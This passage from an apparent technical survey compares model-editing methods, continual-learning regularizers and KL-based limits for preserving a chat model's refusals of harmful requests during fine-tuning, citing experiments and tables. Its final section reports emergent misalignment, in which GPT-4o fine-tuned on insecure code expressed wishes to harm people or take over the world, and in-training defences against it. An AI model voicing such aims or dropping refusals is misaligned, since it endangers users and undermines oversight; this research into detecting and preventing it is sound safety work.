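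| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,800 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | No collapse | 17,000 | No collapse |

Rescaling works like an anchored limit, since the fixed length comes from the original model. It is also easy to set, since varying the length from 4.6 to 6.0 changed the score after 4,000 edits by less than one point. But rescaling limits only the size of the matrix, and it prevents collapse without making the edits local. After all 20,877 edits, Llama with AlphaEdit and rescaling produced 98.0% of the new facts, but its locality score was 60.4%, down from 89.8% before editing.

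The order of edits matters too. AlphaEdit's combined score after 1,500 edits was 81.8 in the usual order but 54.7 when the edits that needed the longest values came first. With rescaling, the scores were 86.3 and 87.7, respectively. So a company that tests an editor on one sequence of 1,500 facts learns little about how it will perform on another sequence unless it also controls the growth.

### The price of a tighter norm limit

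Penalizing changes to the matrix is a more familiar way to restrain its growth. Gupta and colleagues add this term to the MEMIT objective:

λₙ‖W_new − W₀‖²

They observe that a very large λₙ would preserve all the model's abilities but prevent any editing, while a very small one would let the matrix grow freely. With a value between these extremes, the penalty raised MEMIT's edit success from 49.7% to 85.7% and its locality from 51.3% to 58.5% after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. Also stopping each search as soon as the new answer became the most likely one, or within a few steps of that, raised them to 88.8% and 60.1%. The combined method, ENCORE, kept performance on six tests of general ability at about its original level.

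The penalty did not help EMMET, a related method that forces the matrix to produce each new value exactly. At the setting that best preserved Llama-2-7B's general ability, edit success fell from 93.9% to 90.4% and locality from 58.1% to 53.7%, while general ability was no better than without the penalty. Similarly, when Liu, Liu and Li doubled the weight of MEMIT's preservation term, the matrix changed less but the edits succeeded less often.

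A penalty that works for 10,000 edits may also fail after more. In a longer test on real changes to Wikidata, Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that ENCORE collapsed at around 25,000 edits. After 32,541 edits, its average score for success, paraphrases and locality was 3.8%, compared with 63.5% with rescaling. Rescaling seems to do little harm to individual edits, since MEMIT's success rate on 1,000 separate edits was 98.2% with or without it.

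### Projecting by curvature

AlphaEdit is designed to keep a layer's outputs fixed, but some changes to those outputs do not affect the model's answers. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) therefore constrains the answers instead. It minimizes the error on the new facts while keeping a measure of change on a reference dataset below a small tolerance, by removing from each gradient the directions in which the reference loss curves most sharply. For language models, this curvature is the Fisher information used earlier to explain why small weight changes can have large effects.

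They prove that, within one layer, every update that meets AlphaEdit's exact condition also has zero curvature in their sense, because the loss can't change if the layer's outputs don't. Some zero-curvature updates don't meet AlphaEdit's condition, so their constraint allows more updates. They suggest that AlphaEdit damages models because its exact condition is so restrictive that the method has to loosen the threshold to make edits succeed.

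The next table shows the results of 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. The models wrote their own answers, which another language model judged. MMLU tests academic knowledge, IFEval instruction following, and GSM8K school mathematics.

| Method | New facts, with question format | New facts, without it | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
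| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

These results are much worse for AlphaEdit than those of Fang and colleagues, who found no loss of general ability after the same number of edits. The tests and the version of Llama differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But how edits are scored clearly matters. Many editing studies give the model the beginning and length of the correct answer and check only whether it would continue that answer. Ikram and colleagues report that MEMIT and several other methods do well on that kind of test but badly when the model has to write freely.

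CrispEdit preserved general ability well on all three datasets. Without the question format, however, AlphaEdit produced more of the new facts on CounterFact (50.5% against 38.4%) and on the Wikidata changes (73.9% against 28.4%).

CrispEdit does not guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same. It uses a quadratic approximation of the loss and a simplified estimate of the curvature, and it allows updates along directions whose curvature is low but not zero. The standard version also computes the curvature only once, before the first edit, so its estimate of which directions are sensitive can become outdated.

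### Consequences and refusals

A model can get a perfect locality score and still be inconsistent if the edit didn't change other facts that depend on the edited one. For example, one ZsRE edit changes the publisher of the game *Alien Front Online* from Sega to 2K Games. The model's answer for the publisher's parent company should then change to Take-Two Interactive. Locality prompts don't test this because they cover only facts that should stay the same.

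Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested such consequences on a benchmark of questions that take several steps of reasoning. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, the model answered 16.2% correctly, or 16.7% when rescaling was added. After 3,000 edits, it answered 0.04% correctly without rescaling and 17.5% with it. Rescaling kept the editor stable, but the model still got only about one question in six right, although the same editor wrote nearly all the individual facts successfully on other benchmarks. A model can therefore give the new answer when asked directly and still reason from the old one.

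The more serious gap for the company with the chat model is that these editing experiments did not test whether the edited models still refused harmful requests. They measured facts, fluency and general ability. The nearest substitute is the instruction-following score. AlphaEdit's fell from 69.3% to 47.7%, which suggests that its edits can affect behaviour unrelated to the edited facts. CrispEdit's small drop is more encouraging, but following harmless instructions is a different skill from refusing harmful ones.

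The projection could even harm refusals more than editing without it. AlphaEdit restricts every edit to directions that facts from Wikipedia hardly use. If harmful chat requests use some of those directions strongly, the edits will fall where they affect refusals most, and the measured leakage will not reveal it. These experiments do not show whether that happens.

The company could reduce this risk by adding keys from harmful requests to the preserved set, with enough weight that their directions no longer count as empty. Nobody would have to write ideal refusals, because the edit would preserve the model's current outputs for those keys. The protection would still be approximate, for the same reason it is for facts, so the company would have to test refusals after editing and again as edits accumulate.

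## Continual-learning regularizers and the loss of refusals

The central problem of continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network abruptly loses an old skill while learning a new one. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that this happens when training on the new task changes weights the network needed for the old task.

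*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of refusals as a form of forgetting, with refusing harmful requests as the first task and learning the customer's data as the second. It tests whether methods designed to prevent forgetting also preserve refusals. The methods differ mainly in what they hold steady and which prompts they use to check it.

### Four methods

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) holds the weights steady. It adds this penalty to the loss on the new task:

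(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ is that weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher information for the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that are stiffer for the weights that matter more to the old task.

Learning without forgetting (LwF) holds the model's responses to the new data steady. In the version that Alssum and colleagues use, the penalty is

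β × average of ‖h(x) − h*(x)‖² over the customer's data,

where h(x) is the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next token, and h*(x) is the same list in the old model. LwF needs no old data.

Dark experience replay (DER) stores a small set of safety prompts together with the old model's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Its penalty is

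λ × average of ‖z(x) − z*(x)‖² over the stored prompts,

where z(x) contains the current logits and z*(x) the stored ones.

A-GEM, which Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, also stores old examples but has no penalty. At each step it computes the gradient g of the new task's loss and the gradient s of the loss on a random batch of stored examples. If gᵀs is negative, the update would raise the stored loss, so A-GEM replaces g with

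g − (gᵀs / sᵀs) s,

which removes the conflicting part of the step.

### Where the EWC penalty comes from

EWC has a Bayesian justification. For old data A and new data B, Bayes' rule gives

ln p(θ | A, B) = ln p(B | θ) + ln p(θ | A) + constant.

The first term on the right is the new task's loss with its sign reversed. The second term contains everything the old data imply about the weights, which is too complicated to store. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) explains the approximations that reduce that term to a simple penalty.

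1. Training on the old task ended at a local optimum. The gradient of ln p(θ | A) is zero there, so for small moves −ln p(θ | A) is approximately ½ dᵀHd plus a constant, where d is the change in the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives.
2. The model predicts the old data almost perfectly. H is then approximately N × F, where N is the number of old examples.
3. The off-diagonal entries of F are zero. For a model with 8 billion weights, the full matrix would have 64 quintillion entries.
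4. An adjustable strength λ replaces N.

The EWC penalty is λ times the local rule's estimate of the KL divergence on the old task's prompts, except that it omits the Fisher matrix's off-diagonal entries. EWC therefore has the same weaknesses as that rule when parameter changes are large or harms are rare.

Dropping the off-diagonal entries adds another error. Suppose that 1,000 weights contribute equally to the log-odds of refusing a request. If training moves them all by the same amount in the direction that weakens refusals, their effects add up, and the divergence calculated from the full matrix is 1,000 times larger than from the diagonal alone. If half move in each direction, the effects cancel and refusals don't change, but EWC applies the same penalty as before. The penalty can therefore be too weak to prevent harmful drift and can also restrict harmless learning.

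A company that updates its model repeatedly must choose how to carry the penalty from one update to the next. Kirkpatrick and colleagues add a new penalty after each task, centred on the weights at that point. Huszár shows that this counts the earliest data more than once, because the second set of weights already reflects the first penalty. The consistent version keeps a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, with the stiffness for each weight summed over all earlier tasks. This follows Bayesian inference more closely, but the centre moves with every update, so small losses of refusals can accumulate.

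### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Alssum and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school mathematics, film-review classification, or Python code. The methods that replay or consult safety examples could draw on a stored set of them equal in size to 5% of the new data. A separate model judged the replies to three sets of harmful requests.

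The comparison also included Refresh Learning and MagMax. Refresh Learning replays stored examples and adds a brief unlearning step before each update. MagMax merges models after training by keeping, for each weight, the larger of the changes from safety training and the new task. The table gives attack success rates and task scores in percent.

| Method | Maths, attacks | Maths, score | Reviews, attacks | Reviews, score | Code, attacks | Code, score |
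|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |

The 66% rate after unprotected training on mathematics is far above the 1.4% or less that Cao and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after similar training. A model that learned to refuse from 10,000 examples probably loses its refusals more easily than a commercial chat model, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the absolute rates.

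The three methods that use stored safety prompts during training did best. DER's penalty rises as soon as the model starts to change its response to a stored harmful request, however the weights have moved. EWC uses the safety data only once, to compute F before fine-tuning begins. After that, its penalty depends only on the weights, so it relies on the approximation. The results suggest that this approximation was poor. EWC barely restrained training on mathematics, after which the model still answered 44.8% of harmful requests, and on code it cut the task score by more than half. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, too, EWC helped Qwen2.5 much more than Llama-3.1, whose attack success rate on a second benchmark was 31.0% with EWC and 27.8% without it.

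LwF's success is harder to explain, because LwF limits change measured on the customer's data, not on safety prompts. The lemma of Springer and colleagues implies that such a limit need not protect refusals at all. A plausible reason it did is that a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and keeping them all steady on 5,000 mathematics problems leaves little room for change elsewhere. LwF also had the lowest mathematics score in the table, which fits this explanation.

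### Why EWC protects so little

EWC reduces forgetting on the kind of task it was designed for. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, trained a small network on five pairs of image classes in sequence. Average accuracy at the end was 69.5% without EWC and 84.9% with it.

That figure used the exact Fisher information for each example, which few implementations compute. Many use the empirical Fisher, which squares the gradient only for the correct answer. Popular software libraries square the summed gradient of a whole batch. This shortcut still gave 83.4% in van de Ven's test, but on an easier task it needed a λ orders of magnitude larger. A company that copies λ from a published paper may therefore get a penalty that has almost no effect.

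Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a more basic problem when they tested their own importance estimates. They trained an agent on one Atari game and added random noise to its weights. The agent tolerated more noise when it was kept away from the weights that F marked as important, so F does contain useful information. But noise confined to weights that F marked as having no effect, which should have been harmless, hurt the score as much as noise that was merely concentrated on unimportant weights. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

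Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace much of this to vanishing gradients. For a weight in the last layer, the empirical Fisher is the average of

(p − y)² × (sensitivity of the logit to the weight)²,

where p is the probability the model gives an answer and y is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.99, the first factor is 0.0001. If it refuses with probability 0.999999, the factor is one in a trillion. The exact Fisher information also shrinks, but more slowly, to about 0.01 and one in a million. In both versions, the more reliably a model refuses, the less EWC protects its refusals.

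The proposed remedy is to reverse the sign of every logit only while computing the importance of the weights. When there are two possible answers, this swaps their probabilities, so the factor for the first refusal becomes 0.98 instead of 0.0001.

The repaired method did much better than ordinary EWC on images. In one test, a network learned 50 classes and then ten more groups of five. Its final accuracy was 5.8% with ordinary EWC and 58.9% with the repair. The improvement was smaller on four vision-and-language tasks learned in sequence. Accuracy on the first task fell from 67.9% to 18.7% with ordinary EWC, and from 67.7% to 33.6% with the repair.

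Wiest (2026) explains the same fault more generally in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*. If we require the loss on each old example to stay unchanged, and approximate that loss linearly, we get the EWC penalty with the empirical Fisher. This penalty weights each example by the squared size of its error gradient, so examples the model already handles well have little influence.

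By the same reasoning, EWC gives too much importance to examples that the model fits badly. Wiest trained a small classifier on data in which 5% of the labels were wrong, and the mislabeled examples supplied 78% of the total importance. If a few of the company's safety examples contained harmful answers by mistake, EWC might mostly protect the weights behind those answers.

Wiest's own remedy, dividing out the size of the error gradient, reduced the share of the mislabelled examples to about 5%. The next table shows each version's percentage scores on three benchmarks.

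| Method | Image classification | Image segmentation | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 59.8 | 9.5 | 59.7 |
| Liu and Chang's repair | 56.9 | 30.8 | 59.7 |
| Wiest's repair | 63.3 | 46.8 | 59.4 |

These scores come from the best configuration of each method. In a stricter test, with settings chosen on separate data, Wiest's repair beat EWC by 2.0 percentage points on image classification (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1) and performed about the same on language.

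Neither repair improved on EWC for the language model, and neither paper measured refusals. Vanishing gradients may explain part of EWC's poor record on refusals, but the repairs don't address its other approximations. Wiest points out that a single average can hide sensitivity confined to a few inputs. Wiest also notes that a matrix computed once can't reflect changes during training, such as the increase in curvature for refusals that Guo and colleagues found.

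### Harmful examples in the customer's data

Alssum and colleagues also mixed harmful requests and compliant answers into the customer's data. This is a harder test than accidental forgetting, because training then pushes the model directly towards the behaviour the company wants to exclude. The table shows attack success rates (in percent) on the mathematics task as the harmful share of the data rises. Lisa is an earlier defence that also trains on safety data.

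| Method | None | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
| Lisa | 0.0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

LwF appears to withstand 10% harmful data and then collapse. Alssum and colleagues suggest that keeping a model close to its old responses is hard when the new data differ greatly from what it learned before. But on all three tasks, the main results give LwF exactly the same attack success rate with 10% harmful data as with none, and its mathematics and review scores are also identical. One set of figures may have been copied by mistake, so LwF could have begun to fail well before 20%.

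DER degraded slowly. With 10% harmful data, only 5.9% of attacks succeeded after training on reviews and 1.7% after training on code. DER also worked with few stored prompts, as cutting the number from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate on mathematics only from 2.3% to 3.5%. The rate was higher on other models, at 7.1% for Mistral-7B and 4.0% for Gemma-2B, but LwF was worse on both.

A-GEM did almost as well as DER when the training data was harmless. When 10% of the data was harmful, A-GEM's attack success rate was 16.6% after training on mathematics, 15.0% after reviews and 6.8% after code. These rates are hard to reconcile with Alssum and colleagues' statement that A-GEM ensures that the loss on the stored safety examples does not increase. Chaudhry and colleagues say only that A-GEM "tries to ensure" this for the average loss.

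After the projection, the step is at right angles to the gradient of the loss on the stored examples, so that loss stays level only to a first approximation. If the loss curves upwards in the direction of the step, it still rises. The projection doesn't reverse such a rise, because it only removes the part of a step that points up the gradient. It also computes the gradient from a random batch of stored examples instead of all of them. If the optimizer is Adam, its rescaling can mean that the actual step is no longer at right angles to that gradient.

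Alssum and colleagues report attack success but not the loss on the stored prompts, so we can't tell from their results whether that loss rose or stayed level while other harmful requests got through. The comparison with DER suggests that it rose. DER had a store of the same size and did much better, so the stored prompts evidently covered the test requests quite well. DER's penalty also pulls the model back after it has moved. A-GEM has nothing that does this, and neither does ordinary clipping in PPO.

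Even DER's results do not bound how often the model answers untested harmful requests. Its penalty measures change on the stored prompts, and no theorem guarantees that a small change there means a small change on other prompts. The low attack success rates show that the protection generalized to three particular test sets. If the company tests 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests and the model refuses them all, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model answers fewer than about 0.3% of requests drawn in the same way. The test guarantees nothing about other kinds of requests, such as those an attacker has worded to get around refusals.

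### Refusing too much

A model can also score well on attack tests by refusing almost everything. Alssum and colleagues checked for this by giving harmless requests that look harmful to the models trained with 10% harmful data. Models trained without protection refused about 1% of these requests. Models trained with LwF refused 1.4% to 3.0%, depending on the task, compared with 8.9% to 16.1% for DER and 8.5% to 23.5% for Lisa.

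They attribute the difference to the extra safety data that DER and Lisa use. They describe DER's store as consisting of harmful requests with refusals, so it contains no examples of requests the model should answer. Some of the excess refusals may also come from the original safety training, since DER keeps the model close to its state after that training. The company could also store harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with the old model's logits for each. That would penalize drift towards refusing those requests, but it would not correct refusals the old model already made.

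## Whether distance from the original model predicts forgetting

LwF preserved refusals surprisingly well, although it held the model's responses steady only on the customer's data. This may be part of a broader pattern. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and the original, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicts how much the model forgets of its other abilities. This finding is the best empirical argument for limiting how far a model's outputs move.

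They first compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, then tested older abilities such as coding and instruction following on six benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, the older abilities stayed nearly level with reinforcement learning but declined with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so there was no explicit limit on their distance from the original model.

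### A task with many right answers

Finding the cause required far more training runs than is practical with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task called ParityMNIST. A network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, any even digit is correct. The researchers first trained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, which involves classifying pictures of clothes. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured forgetting as the drop in its accuracy on clothes.

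Reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity. Supervised fine-tuning used one arbitrary choice of correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. The researchers collected about 500 results per method by varying the training settings and saving networks partway through training.

The results for both methods fell on one curve when plotted against KL. A quadratic function of KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The table compares other measures of change.

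| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task (original model first) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (L2) | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

The Fisher-weighted measure is close to the EWC penalty. Although it was computed on inputs from the old task, it predicted forgetting of that task much less well than KL divergence on the new task did. This is consistent with EWC's poor record on refusals.

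Some of the fit comes from the experimental design, because training longer or at a higher learning rate tends to increase both KL and forgetting. But that alone would not put different methods on the same curve. Two further experiments tested the explanation more directly.

In the first, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which perfectly accurate distribution of labels was closest to the original network's. Suppose that, for some even digit, the original network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 12% and the odd labels 40% in total. The closest perfectly accurate distribution gives each even label 20%, and its reverse KL from the original is 0.51 nats. Always answering 0 is equally accurate but has a reverse KL of 2.12 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from the closest distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

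In the second experiment, a distillation test, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on the answers of another model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The new model had the same trade-off between accuracy and forgetting as its teacher. Supervised fine-tuning could therefore cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, about as much, or less, depending on which answers it taught. This suggests that the learned distribution causes the forgetting, rather than the algorithm.

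Reinforcement learning usually keeps a model close to the original because it can only reinforce answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, an idealized version converges to the policy that, of all perfect policies, has the smallest reverse KL from the starting point. The proof assumes the set of possible policies has a mathematical structure that neural networks generally lack. In a chemistry experiment, reinforcing only correct answers worked about as well as also penalizing wrong ones, so the benefit seems to come from training on the model's own current outputs.

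The fit was weaker for the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates. They also acknowledge they can't explain why a large change on the new task disrupts old abilities.

### Where the relation weakens

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning on one of three tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 28 to 39 percentage points on other tests. After reinforcement learning, it lost at most 3.4 points with GRPO and at most 7.7 with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. But KL predicted forgetting less reliably in their experiments. Across 18 runs with two small models, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain only 27% of the variation.

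The table gives the average drop in score on other tests, in percentage points, and the forward KL on the new task. "Own answers" means supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the original model wrote, and "expert answers" come from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

| New task | Training | Llama 1B, loss | Llama 1B, KL | Qwen 1.5B, loss | Qwen 1.5B, KL |
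|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Own answers | 6.9 | 52.4 | 3.0 | 25.0 |
| Instructions | Expert answers | 26.2 | 61.1 | 6.2 | 47.8 |
| Instructions | Reinforcement | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Knowledge | Own answers | 34.6 | 39.3 | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| Knowledge | Expert answers | 28.9 | 48.4 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| Knowledge | Reinforcement | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Countdown | Own answers | 25.3 | 796.7 | 19.5 | 896.1 |
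| Countdown | Expert answers | 24.2 | 1,254.7 | 29.5 | 846.6 |
| Countdown | Reinforcement | −0.6 | 70.6 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

Reinforcement learning had the smallest KL and the least forgetting every time. But between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning on the same model and task, the run with the larger KL had less forgetting in four of six cases.

Much of the disagreement with *RL's Razor* probably comes from pooling the tasks. Tasks with long answers tend to have larger total divergences. Qwen lost 14.0 points at a KL of 3.0 on the knowledge task but only 0.9 points at a KL of 34.9 on Countdown. The correlation within each task, calculated from the table, is 0.75 for instructions, 0.90 for knowledge and 0.90 for Countdown. ParityMNIST avoided this problem because it was a single task with one-label answers.

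Six runs per task is a small sample, though, and on Countdown the correlation disappears without the reinforcement learning runs. A company that wanted to use KL as a warning sign would have to find a new threshold for each task by training several models and measuring what they forget.

The heavy forgetting after training on a model's own answers is harder to explain. Sampling answers from a model and keeping only the correct ones produces exactly the always-correct distribution closest to the original model, which worked best in ParityMNIST. Yet the KL in these runs was large, so the trained models evidently did not match that distribution. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per question. Five samples represent a distribution over long texts poorly, and repeated training on them may teach the model their particular wording. When the researchers generated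 new answers before each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared.

They also removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, which made little difference to the trade-off between learning and forgetting, except for Llama models trained on instructions. So a small KL and good retention can occur together without an explicit limit causing either.

### Adding limits to supervised fine-tuning

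Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested an explicit limit in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* by applying PPO's clipping to supervised training. Their method treats every token of a given answer as a good action with an advantage of 1. A token stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 1.28 times as likely as it was under a recent copy of the model. The method replaces this copy every few gradient steps, so the limit is a per-step one.

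They trained two chat models on long solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives average scores in percent. The "other abilities" average covers seven tests, including instruction following.

| Model and training | Mathematics | Other abilities | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 38.0 | 59.9 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 48.0 | 57.9 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KL penalty | 47.1 | 57.4 | 55.4 |
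| Qwen2.5-7B, clipping | 47.0 | 61.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 20.1 | 52.7 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 36.8 | 50.5 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KL penalty | 34.5 | 49.3 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, clipping | 35.9 | 59.3 | 69.8 |

Clipping preserved far more than ordinary training, with slightly worse performance in mathematics. The KL penalty preserved barely more than ordinary training, but Zhu and colleagues report only one penalty weight, so a stronger penalty might have done better.

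They also tried an anchored limit, clipping against the original model throughout. Qwen then scored 76.5% on instruction following, but its score on a mathematics competition rose only from 11.3% before training to 13.0%, compared with 19.4% with the moving copy. The anchored version preserved old abilities largely by preventing new learning. The moving version allows much more total change. Even if no ratio exceeded 1.28, a token with a probability of 0.001 could approach certainty after 28 replacements of the copy.

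The timing of the limit also matters. When training began with ordinary fine-tuning and then switched to clipping, mathematics scores improved, but instruction following ended at 55.1% for Qwen and 33.1% for Llama. As in PPO, clipping can slow further changes but doesn't reverse earlier ones.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) restricts the weights instead. Singular value decomposition breaks a weight matrix into simple parts, each of which turns one input direction into one output direction with a certain strength. The method penalizes changes among the strongest directions by adding

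λ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

to the loss. W₀ is the original matrix, and the columns of U and V are its 768 strongest output and input directions. These directions serve as a cheap substitute for the sensitive directions that the Fisher information would identify. The substitute is rough, because in the layer examined the protected block contained only about 20% of the total squared gradient.

The penalty's benefits were modest. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's average on six other tests fell from 54.1% to 52.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 53.4% with the penalty. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average fell from 47.3% to 41.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 42.8% with the penalty. Llama's average rose slightly with either method.

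The same paper tested a penalty on changes to all the weights. In a test with one answer per question, this kept Qwen2.5-7B's average at 55.2%, compared with 55.3% originally and 51.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the safety score, one of the six in that average, fell from 74.5% to 70.1% with both methods. A limit can therefore preserve average ability without preserving safety, though this is only one example. The paper doesn't define its safety benchmark, and Llama's safety score rose slightly under the same penalty.

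### Refusals after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may preserve a model's refusals if it keeps the model close to the original. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) examined six Qwen2.5 models that had learned mathematics or coding from automatically checked answers. They tested safety with 1,418 unsafe prompts from five datasets and found that this training maintained or improved it.

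The result is encouraging, but the comparison with supervised fine-tuning is weak. The two supervised models came from other teams and were trained on different data, so the algorithm was not the only difference. Three of the six reinforcement learning models also started from versions without instruction tuning. Those versions probably refused few requests to begin with, so they had little refusal behavior to lose.

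*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* provides some independent support. In its experiments, 12 fine-tuned models received a further stage of training, consisting of 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The safety score rose for ten of them, and the largest fall was 2.1 points. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets among their five tests of forgetting but reported only the average over all five. That average could stay the same even if the score on one safety dataset fell by ten points, provided the other four scores each rose by 2.5.

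Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. The ideal policy under a KL penalty makes successful answers more likely. If success and safety are statistically independent among the original model's answers to a prompt, this reweighting doesn't change the average safety of answers to that prompt. The condition always holds for a harmful request if no answer to it earns a reward.

But the theorem describes a policy that can change its answers to each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it on mathematics can change how it answers harmful requests that never appeared in training.

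For cases where independence fails, they prove that

change in safety on a prompt ≤ √χ²,

where χ² is the divergence between the new and original models on that same prompt. A divergence of 0.01 would allow a change of up to ten percentage points. As with the similar bound on average reward, multiplying by the standard deviation of safety under the original model gives a tighter result. If the original model complies with a request 0.7% of the time, the same divergence then allows a rise of only about 0.8 points. This does bound a specified harm, but the company would have to know the divergence on the harmful request itself.

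KL on the new task cannot replace a direct test of the model's old abilities, just as KL measured on recipes could not reveal lost refusals. The curve in *RL's Razor* describes how much ability models typically lost in particular experiments. Even an R² of 0.96 does not put an upper limit on how much another model might lose.

A model can also stop refusing harmful requests without forgetting how to recognize them. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original chat models' internal states, then applied them unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned models. At the last token of the request, the classifiers still separated the two kinds in every model, including those that complied with most harmful requests. Just before the answer began, however, the internal states for harmful requests had moved closer to those for harmless ones. A test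 of whether a model can still recognize harmful requests could therefore miss the loss of refusals.

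## Tests of step-size limits against emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. In some of them, it expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world. A copy trained on secure code did not give such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

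Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment. They point out that the original rate of misaligned answers was about 20% on eight questions selected afterwards for their interesting answers, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. In the repeat, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on secure code. The insecure-code model still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, against 99.0% for the secure-code model, so a company that tested only refusals would have seen almost no difference.

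Emergent misalignment is a hard test for a step-size limit because the harm appears in answers to questions very unlike the training data. The company can easily measure how much its model has changed on a customer's coding examples, but for the limit to work, the coverage premise must also hold for questions about boredom, marriage and political power.

### A KL penalty on the customer's data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five ways to prevent emergent misalignment during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad advice on law, medicine and security. In each run, they trained with LoRA for one pass over 5,400 examples.

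Two of the five methods are anchored step-size limits. One is a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, computed on the customer's training examples. The other penalizes the squared distance between the hidden states of the new and original models at every fifth layer.

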